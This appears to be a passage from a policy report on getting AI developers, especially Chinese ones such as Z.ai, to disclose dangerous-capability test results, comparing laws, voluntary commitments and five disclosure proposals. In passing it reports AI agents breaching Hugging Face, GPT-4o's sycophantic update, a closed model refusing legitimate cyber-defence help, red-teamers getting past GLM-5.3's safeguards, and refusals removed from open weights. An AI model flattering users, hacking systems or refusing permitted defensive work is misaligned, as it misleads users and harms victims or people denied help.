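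Z.ai encountered the limits of this system in 2026. It had created a public ledger of flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, and said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says that future findings will appear in state databases.

Colville sees this as evidence that the government controls the channels through which Chinese developers can disclose. That is plausible, but he cites no order to remove the list. Z.ai may have acted from caution, or decided that a record of its model's hacking successes no longer helped the company. If every flaw on the list was already public, removing it did little to protect anyone. The removal also deprived outsiders of an unusually concrete capability disclosure, which they could have checked flaw by flaw.

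### The draft export ban

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. Ding and Anderson describe the proposal and the models that Chinese companies released around the same time.

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so people can't download and alter the full version. The connection to Z.ai's security reviews of GLM-5.3 is less clear, since they took place in August.

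It is hard to say how much of this the draft caused. Reports of possible export limits had circulated since July. That month, Chinese developers told Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Companies may also have worried about misuse. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

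If the ban takes effect, it could make Chinese developers less willing to publish high cyber scores. Until now, a score like the one Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 has been good advertising. Under the ban, an official could cite the same score to argue that the model should not leave China, and the developer could lose revenue from foreign customers, who supply a growing share of Chinese developers' income.

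A low score would become useful instead, because it could help a developer show that its model is safe to export. Developers might then publish more cyber results, but these would be less reliable, because a company that wants a low score has a strong incentive to test with little elicitation. Developers might also publish results on defensive skills and leave out offensive ones.

The ban could also hinder outside testing. If Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, evaluators will need permission to test them properly. However, fewer attackers would have the weights, which is a real benefit. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, says removing cyber material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but notes that no method eliminates the risk.

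Some observers doubt that safety is the main purpose of the ban. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber-capable models as strategic assets. If he is right, officials may object to detailed capability reports even when they contain no dangerous instructions, because they show other governments how strong China's models are.

### What investors are entitled to know

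Securities law gives outsiders another way to learn about AI dangers. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the statement is false about something important or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. These rules also apply to foreign companies that sell shares in America, regardless of how much computing power a company uses.

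Anthropic came under these rules when it filed its own registration statement in October 2026. Before that, the main legal risk of publishing a sycophancy score or an uplift trial was action by regulators or injured users. Now shareholders may also compare Anthropic's system cards with what the company told them. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep the documents consistent, and perhaps to have lawyers remove the kind of frank remarks that made its earlier cards informative.

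Securities law protects investors, so it covers a danger only if it could affect the share price. A model that could help someone start an epidemic matters to investors because it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The company can often satisfy the rule with a general warning that people might misuse its products, without disclosing what the model can do.

Hong Kong has similar rules, which apply to two of the Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's count, Z.ai and MiniMax. Both listed their shares there in January 2026, and each had to publish a prospectus with a section on risks. A listed company must also announce, as soon as it reasonably can, important information that could move its share price.

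Hong Kong's disclosure rules may impose the strongest existing legal duty on a Chinese developer to tell the public about a serious AI incident. If one of Z.ai's agents broke into a foreign company, mainland rules would require a report only to officials, but Hong Kong's might require an announcement to the market. Hong Kong's regulator can waive this duty when disclosure would break the law elsewhere, so the mainland authorities could still keep an incident secret. Nobody has tested these rules in an AI case.

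Securities rules also penalize companies that promote a product's strengths but leave out the related risks. A developer that advertises its model's cyber skill to customers can't safely tell investors that it knows of no related risk. For a company that sells shares, it is often safest to disclose both the skill and the risk, which is better disclosure than the marketing incentive alone would produce.

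### Whether any law covers sycophancy

None of the three American state laws requires a developer to measure sycophancy, which falls outside their shared definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could release another update like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, leave sycophancy out of its report, and still comply with SB 53.

Laws on companion chatbots come a little closer to covering sycophancy. A separate California law, SB 243, requires companies that run them to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide and to publish its details. This addresses one of the worst consequences of a model that agrees with everything, but a company can comply without measuring how often its model flatters people. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required plans to protect children from large chatbots, but not a sycophancy test.

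The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. This category mainly covers persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. A developer might include sycophancy in this assessment, especially if its model encouraged delusions in many users, but ordinary flattery probably falls outside the category.

China may come closest, because its rules already concern what a chatbot does to its users. In December 2025, the government published draft rules on human-like chatbots that prohibited providers from manipulating users' emotions or making dependence a design goal. A model trained to please people could easily break such rules. But the draft did not require companies to publish how often their models flatter people, so Chinese users would still have had no figures to compare.

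## Cross-border commitments and proposals for extending disclosure

American and European disclosure laws are hard to enforce against a company with no assets there, and Chinese rules require reports to officials, not to the public. Since 2024, developers and governments have tried to fill these gaps with voluntary promises that cover several countries. Companies have done better at publishing their policies than their test results.

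### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Singer (2025) describes the main promises in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The companies would search for severe threats through red-teaming, be open about what their models can and can't do, and decide in advance which risks were unacceptable and how to respond if a model reached them. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

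By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's count. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in February 2025, the month of the deadline. METR also counted frameworks from Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original sixteen. The six signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

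The figure is lower when the content of the frameworks is considered. By METR's count, at most nine of the sixteen signatories (56%) had set capability thresholds, and at most eight (50%) had written down when they would stop.

Publication of test results is more uneven. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers seven of the signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published test results for at least four of the five dangers the index tracks. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had published one cyber score, and Mistral had published none. Z.ai still had no framework, more than two years after promising one.

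A company's signature is weak evidence that it will publish tests. The five signatories that published tests are all American-owned, and some had begun before the summit. There was no penalty for breaking the pledge, and nobody was responsible for announcing which companies had.

### The Chinese commitments

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. Singer reports that the organisers had approached others, so their absence didn't necessarily mean they weren't interested. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work.

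Singer found that the two texts were similar and sometimes identical. The Chinese signatories also promised to red-team their models and to be open with governments and the public about the models' risks. Their text goes further than the Seoul one on data security and critical infrastructure, and it has a line on safety measures for open-source projects. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not centre on thresholds. Singer suggests that such limits may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI.

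The lack of thresholds matters for disclosure because a company that has promised only to test and be transparent can stay silent without ever clearly breaking its promise. If it has defined a dangerous level, it must eventually decide whether its model has reached that level, as OpenAI did with Astra.

DeepSeek's record since signing is poor. Its safety evaluation of R1 came out months after the model, and it published no tests for severe dangers with V3.2 or V4. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases suggests that DeepSeek is not unusual, although many of those releases came before the pledge.

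The Chinese pledge may still become more important than the Seoul one. Singer points out that the same alliance drew up recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, Chinese developers might have to test for severe dangers. Judging by China's existing rules, they would probably report the results to officials.

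### The Hiroshima reports and the Frontier Model Forum

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, a body of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework for companies that follow the code. The framework is a questionnaire with seven sections on subjects such as risk evaluation, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round that April. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, but no major Chinese developer.

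This is the closest thing to an international disclosure form, and anyone can read the answers side by side. However, companies mostly describe their procedures in prose. A developer can complete the whole form without giving a score for any model, so a full set of answers may disclose nothing about capabilities.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company can be more specific with a few rivals bound by an agreement than with the public. But outsiders can't tell how much the members have shared, and all the members were American companies.

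The Hugging Face breach shows a limit of private sharing. OpenAI identified its own models as involved only a day before it said so publicly, so a private warning could not have reached Anthropic much sooner. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, but companies can't share warnings under an agreement if their own staff haven't reported them to management.

### Evaluators inside the companies

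On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to do the same.

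The outcome of the two pledges is unclear. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which records they can see, and whether they can publish without the company's permission. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report is a fair standard for comparison, because METR saw unpublished data and could still disagree with the company in public. An embedded evaluator without that freedom might make a company safer but would tell outsiders very little.

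### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. External audits and board oversight provide further checks, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which also reports that Washington was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

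CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, each signatory agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

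The dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul pledge was, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the milestones don't include publishing test results or the auditor's findings, so companies can meet all of them without telling the public anything new about a model. The signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) are all U.S. companies.

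### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. They signed nothing on AI at that stage, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

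Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open. The two sides had also not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were still open when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

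Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the part of the dialogue closest to disclosure. If the exchange happens, evaluators in each country could learn how those in the other run tests, which would make their results easier to compare even if no company published more.

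It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

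Even if the incident channel worked as planned, a government could warn another only about what its own companies had told it. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach, even though Australia is an American ally with an email address for such reports. A channel between Washington and Beijing would put two governments between the developer and the victim. It would shorten the delay only if developers had to notify their own governments quickly and those governments then told the victim.

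### Who gains from disclosure, and who fears it

Supporters of wider disclosure argue that rival countries share an interest in it, because an attacker can use any model from anywhere. The Hugging Face breach is an example. American AI agents breached the American company, and Asia Society notes that it defended itself with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, after a closed American model refused its requests for help with cyber defence. Hugging Face therefore had good reason to want to know what the Chinese model could do.

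Smaller companies can reply that the burden falls more heavily on them, even if the interest is shared. Many tests cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and the leading companies' reports tend to set the standard for everyone else. Chinese developers make a similar complaint about their shortage of computing power. The objection is weaker for cheap tests of released models than for uplift trials or weeks of expert attack. It also doesn't apply to Alibaba, which can afford both kinds of testing.

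Some people value disclosure as a source of intelligence. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could conclude that Washington wants the talks for that reason. Trump worries about revealing American advances to China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

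This objection applies mainly to unreleased models and training methods, since rivals can test released models themselves. A proposal that starts with released models therefore avoids most of the objection, but it doesn't cover dangers that arise inside a company before release.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, is more pessimistic. She argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that fear of losing to China will block any agreement, however large the American lead. Amodei argues in his essay that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She concludes that they always want a larger lead, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

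She also disputes several reasons people give for expecting China to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but its AI companies lack the advanced chips to use it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Estimates of the lead vary enough that officials who fear China can cite a small one and officials who oppose sharing can cite a large one. Trump put the lead at one to two years in September. Britain's AISI, which tested only cyber skills, had earlier estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

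Qian's argument applies more strongly to slowing down than to disclosure, because a company can publish a test result and keep building at the same speed. The September agreement on an incident channel also shows that the two governments can make limited deals while competing. But each side distrusts the other. Asia Society's contacts in China were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Proposals that need little trust therefore have the best chance.

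### Five proposals compared

The table applies the same four questions to five ways of getting reluctant companies to disclose.

| Proposal | What the company gains | Which secrets it risks | How others check its claims | Whether it works for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common template | Cheaper reporting, easier comparison with rivals | Few, if the form covers scores and not methods | Outsiders repeat the public tests | Yes, very well |
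| Confidential filing | Proof of good faith without bad publicity | Many, if the body leaks or serves a rival state | The body repeats some tests | Yes, if the company files before release |
| Reciprocal disclosure | Its rivals' results | As many as its rivals give up | Rivals test one another's models | Yes, for scores |
| Graded audits | A credible mark for buyers and insurers | Internal records, seen by a few people | The auditor examines records and staff | Mainly before release |
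| Conditions from customers and hosts | Sales and distribution | Whatever the buyer insists on | The buyer or host tests the model or requires an audit | Partly, because copies circulate elsewhere |

### A common reporting template

A template for capability disclosure could be much shorter than the Hiroshima questionnaire. For each danger, a company would report the model version, the test, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place, the score, and a human or other baseline for comparison. It would also say who, if anyone, had checked the result. The STREAM checklist already covers most of this for chemical and biological benchmarks.

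The most useful part of a disclosure template would be its treatment of missing results. If companies can leave a line blank, readers can't tell whether a test was never run or went badly. The template could instead allow only three answers: a score, "not tested", or "tested but withheld" with a reason. A company with a bad result could then no longer appear untested without lying. In Dye's theory, though, this also makes testing less attractive, so the template would need a short list of tests that every company with a sufficiently capable model must run.

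For an open-weight model, it would help to include the score after someone removes the refusals, because users can do this themselves. It would also help to include a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Evaluators in any country could use the hash to confirm that they were testing the model the company had reported on.

Asia Society reports that speakers in a session on cooperation at a July conference in Shanghai argued that countries don't need the same laws if they share vocabularies and protocols, such as common categories of incident and a common format for reports. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common rules to avoid collisions. The precedent is encouraging because neither navy had to trust the other or reveal how its ships worked. However, each navy could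 see whether the other was following the rules. Outsiders can similarly check a released model's scores, but they can't check tests run inside a company.

### Confidential filing

A company that won't publish a result may still be willing to give it to a body that keeps it secret. The European AI Office already receives such reports by law. In June 2026, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring.

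It is hard to find a body that companies in rival countries would trust. Z.ai is very unlikely to send its unpublished results to CAISI, and Chinese rules would prevent it from including details of undisclosed software flaws. Several people in China told Asia Society, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A standard is easier to agree on than an inspectorate because it does not require states to admit foreign inspectors. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in July, would be poorly suited to host the standard at present because no major Western democracy has joined.

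A more practical design would let each company file in its own country and have the national bodies recognise one another's tests. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill for this. But Asia Society points out that the laboratory also builds its own models, and it found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to other developers' models. Foreign governments would have to accept results from a laboratory that depends on the state and competes with the companies it tests.

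A company could limit the damage from such doubts by publishing a hash of the filed report on the day of release, which would not reveal the report's contents. If the model later caused harm, the company would have to produce a report that matched the hash, so it could not rewrite the report to hide what it had known. The hash would prove that the report existed by the release date, but the report could still have been dishonest when it was filed.

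Filing a report after release is nearly useless for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. The body would need the report, and preferably the weights, early enough for a warning to change the decision whether to release the model.

### Disclosure that waits for rivals

A company might publish more if it knew its competitors would do the same. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 units from reading the other's report, which helps them find faults in their own models and judge the risks they face. A company that publishes loses 2 units if it does so alone but only 1 unit if both publish, since customers and critics can then compare it with someone else.

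If both companies publish their reports, each gets a net 2 units (3 − 1). If neither publishes, each gets nothing. If only one publishes, it loses 2 and the other gets 3. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and both end up with nothing. Under a conditional pledge, each report comes out only if the other does, so neither company can read its rival's report without publishing its own. Each company then has to choose between publishing for 2 units and staying silent for nothing.

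A neutral party could hold both reports and release them together. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this informally in 2025, when they tested each other's models and both published their results that August. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a looser example, since Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI.

A pledge that takes effect only if every company joins is likely to fail when there are many companies. If ten companies each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or 35%. The chance that at least eight agree is 93%. A pledge that requires only eight would be much more likely to take effect, but it would let the two most reluctant companies stay out.

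If disclosure depends on rivals doing the same, a leading developer could use a rival's silence as an excuse to stop publishing results it now releases freely. Anthropic's promise to pause became much weaker once it depended on the company's lead over competitors. A reciprocal scheme should therefore apply only to information beyond what companies already publish, such as results on internal models. It also needs to define exactly which disclosures count as equivalent, or a company that shares an uplift trial might receive only a single refusal score in return.

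### Audits in four grades

Audits differ in how much assurance they give, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine the whole organisation.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They think the leading companies should soon aim for AAL-2, which requires more access to private information and relies less on a company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result, which would supply the verification that Milgrom's theory requires.

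Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems to include models up to a year behind the best. GLM-5.2 qualifies on AISI's estimate of its cyber skills, so the proposal would cover Z.ai as well as OpenAI. To encourage companies to participate, they suggest that governments require audits when buying AI systems for sensitive uses and require frontier companies to hold insurance against AI risks. Insurers have a direct reason to want honest audits, because they pay for the losses when an audit misses a risk.

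The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait between working in the industry and working as auditors.

For years, Beijing cited state secrets in refusing to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in America. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to expel those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the two governments agreed to let inspectors work in Hong Kong. China thus accepted foreign checks on sensitive records once its companies risked losing their American listings. But the training methods of a model that can attack computer networks are more sensitive than financial records, and foreign auditors would need a similar threat or reward to gain access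 to a Chinese AI company.

Audits are also limited for open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the system changes, but users can change an open-weight model within hours. An auditor can confirm that the developer tested the model properly before release, including with its refusals removed, but can't say anything useful about the thousands of altered versions that follow.

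### Conditions set by customers and hosts

Customers, cloud companies and sites that distribute models could refuse to deal with a developer that doesn't disclose. This would penalize nondisclosure without government enforcement, so it could reach companies that ignore foreign law. The incentive to disclose would be strong for Chinese developers that depend on foreign customers for growth.

A large customer can ask for more than a template. A bank might require test results under a confidentiality agreement, or hire someone to repeat the tests. But buyers will mostly ask about dangers to themselves. A bank cares much more about whether emails can hijack an AI agent (a test on which GLM-5.2 did well) than about whether the model would help a stranger grow a virus. Customer pressure alone would probably produce more disclosure about security and reliability than about weapons.

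Cloud companies and hosting sites could set the same condition for every model they carry. A site could require a completed disclosure template before it lists a model above a certain capability. Z.ai could still distribute the weights through its own website or a Chinese host, so the condition would only make the model less convenient to get. That might be enough to persuade developers to comply, since they want their models to be popular and most users choose the easiest source.

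Some of the largest cloud companies also build models, which creates a risk of abuse. Google or Amazon could set conditions that its own models meet easily but a cheap Chinese competitor doesn't. An independent template would reduce this risk. Hosts would also have to apply the rule to American developers, including xAI when it releases a model before publishing the model card.

### How the proposals would work for Z.ai

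Z.ai is the best Chinese test case because it has more reasons to disclose than most. It signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, sells to foreign customers, and is listed in Hong Kong. It has also begun to publish cyber scores. DeepSeek would be much harder to persuade to disclose because it doesn't depend on revenue from customers.

Z.ai could start with the template for its next model. Publishing another ExploitBench score would risk few secrets, and anyone could check it by downloading the weights. The new information would be the score with refusals removed and a biology result. These would probably look bad at first. Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's controls in at least 64% of its simulated attacks, and Z.ai would have to report something similar if it filled in the template honestly.

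Z.ai also has to consider its own government, because a high published cyber score could count against the company under the draft export ban. A template with ranges could help, but a range such as 50% to 60% would give customers, evaluators and any officials who wanted to restrict the model nearly as much information as an exact score. Only Beijing can remove this risk, for instance by promising not to use published results against the companies that publish them.

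Timing is easier to fix. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safety. The British and American institutes took seven days to publish a limited set of cyber results for Kimi K3, so Shanghai AI Laboratory or another Chinese evaluator could run similar tests within Z.ai's two-week delay. Biology evaluations would take longer. The European code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, which would double the wait to four weeks.

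Reciprocal pledges would probably work best among Chinese companies at first. Alibaba has already published a comparison that made GLM-5.3 look bad, so Z.ai gains little from silence on that subject and could gain from a pledge that also binds Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. An AAL-1 audit could follow, perhaps by a firm in Hong Kong, where Z.ai already reports to investors. An AAL-2 audit would give outsiders access to private records. Z.ai is unlikely to accept one unless a major customer or insurer makes it worthwhile.

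### How they would work for a small European developer

An imaginary company in Lisbon has 30 employees and spends €5 million a year. It downloads GLM-5.3, trains it further on medical texts, and sells the result to hospitals. If a full audit cost €200,000, it would take up 4% of the company's annual budget, but only 0.001% of the budget of a developer that spends €20 billion a year. A rule that treated the two alike would favour the larger one, as critics of disclosure fear.

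The Lisbon company doesn't need a full audit, because most of what its model can do comes from GLM-5.3. It could cite Z.ai's report and test only what it has changed. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless, so the most important test is whether the company's model has lost any of its refusals.

That test requires few resources. Suppose the company sends 500 harmful requests to both versions, and the original refuses 90% of them while the medical version refuses 84%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500), or 2.1 points. The true fall is therefore probably between 2 and 10 points, which is enough to show that the training did some damage. With only 100 requests, the range would run from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3, so the company couldn't tell whether the training had done any damage.

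Hospitals have the most influence here. They could include a one-page version of the template in their purchasing terms, and the company would gain sales by completing it. Confidential filing would add little, since the company has few results it would want to hide. Reciprocity would add even less, because larger rivals won't change what they publish to match a company of 30 people. Several small developers could share the cost of an auditor, particularly if they all started from the same model.

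This depends on Z.ai publishing something to cite. If it doesn't, the Lisbon company must run the missing tests itself or build on another model with a better report. If small developers chose base models by the quality of their reports, Z.ai would have a commercial reason to disclose, even without government action.

Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI, but it trains its own models and has signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code. The code already requires full reports to the AI Office on models with systemic risk, so publishing a summary of a report would take little extra work and reveal only what Mistral chose to include. European governments that buy its models could ask for such a summary in their next contract.
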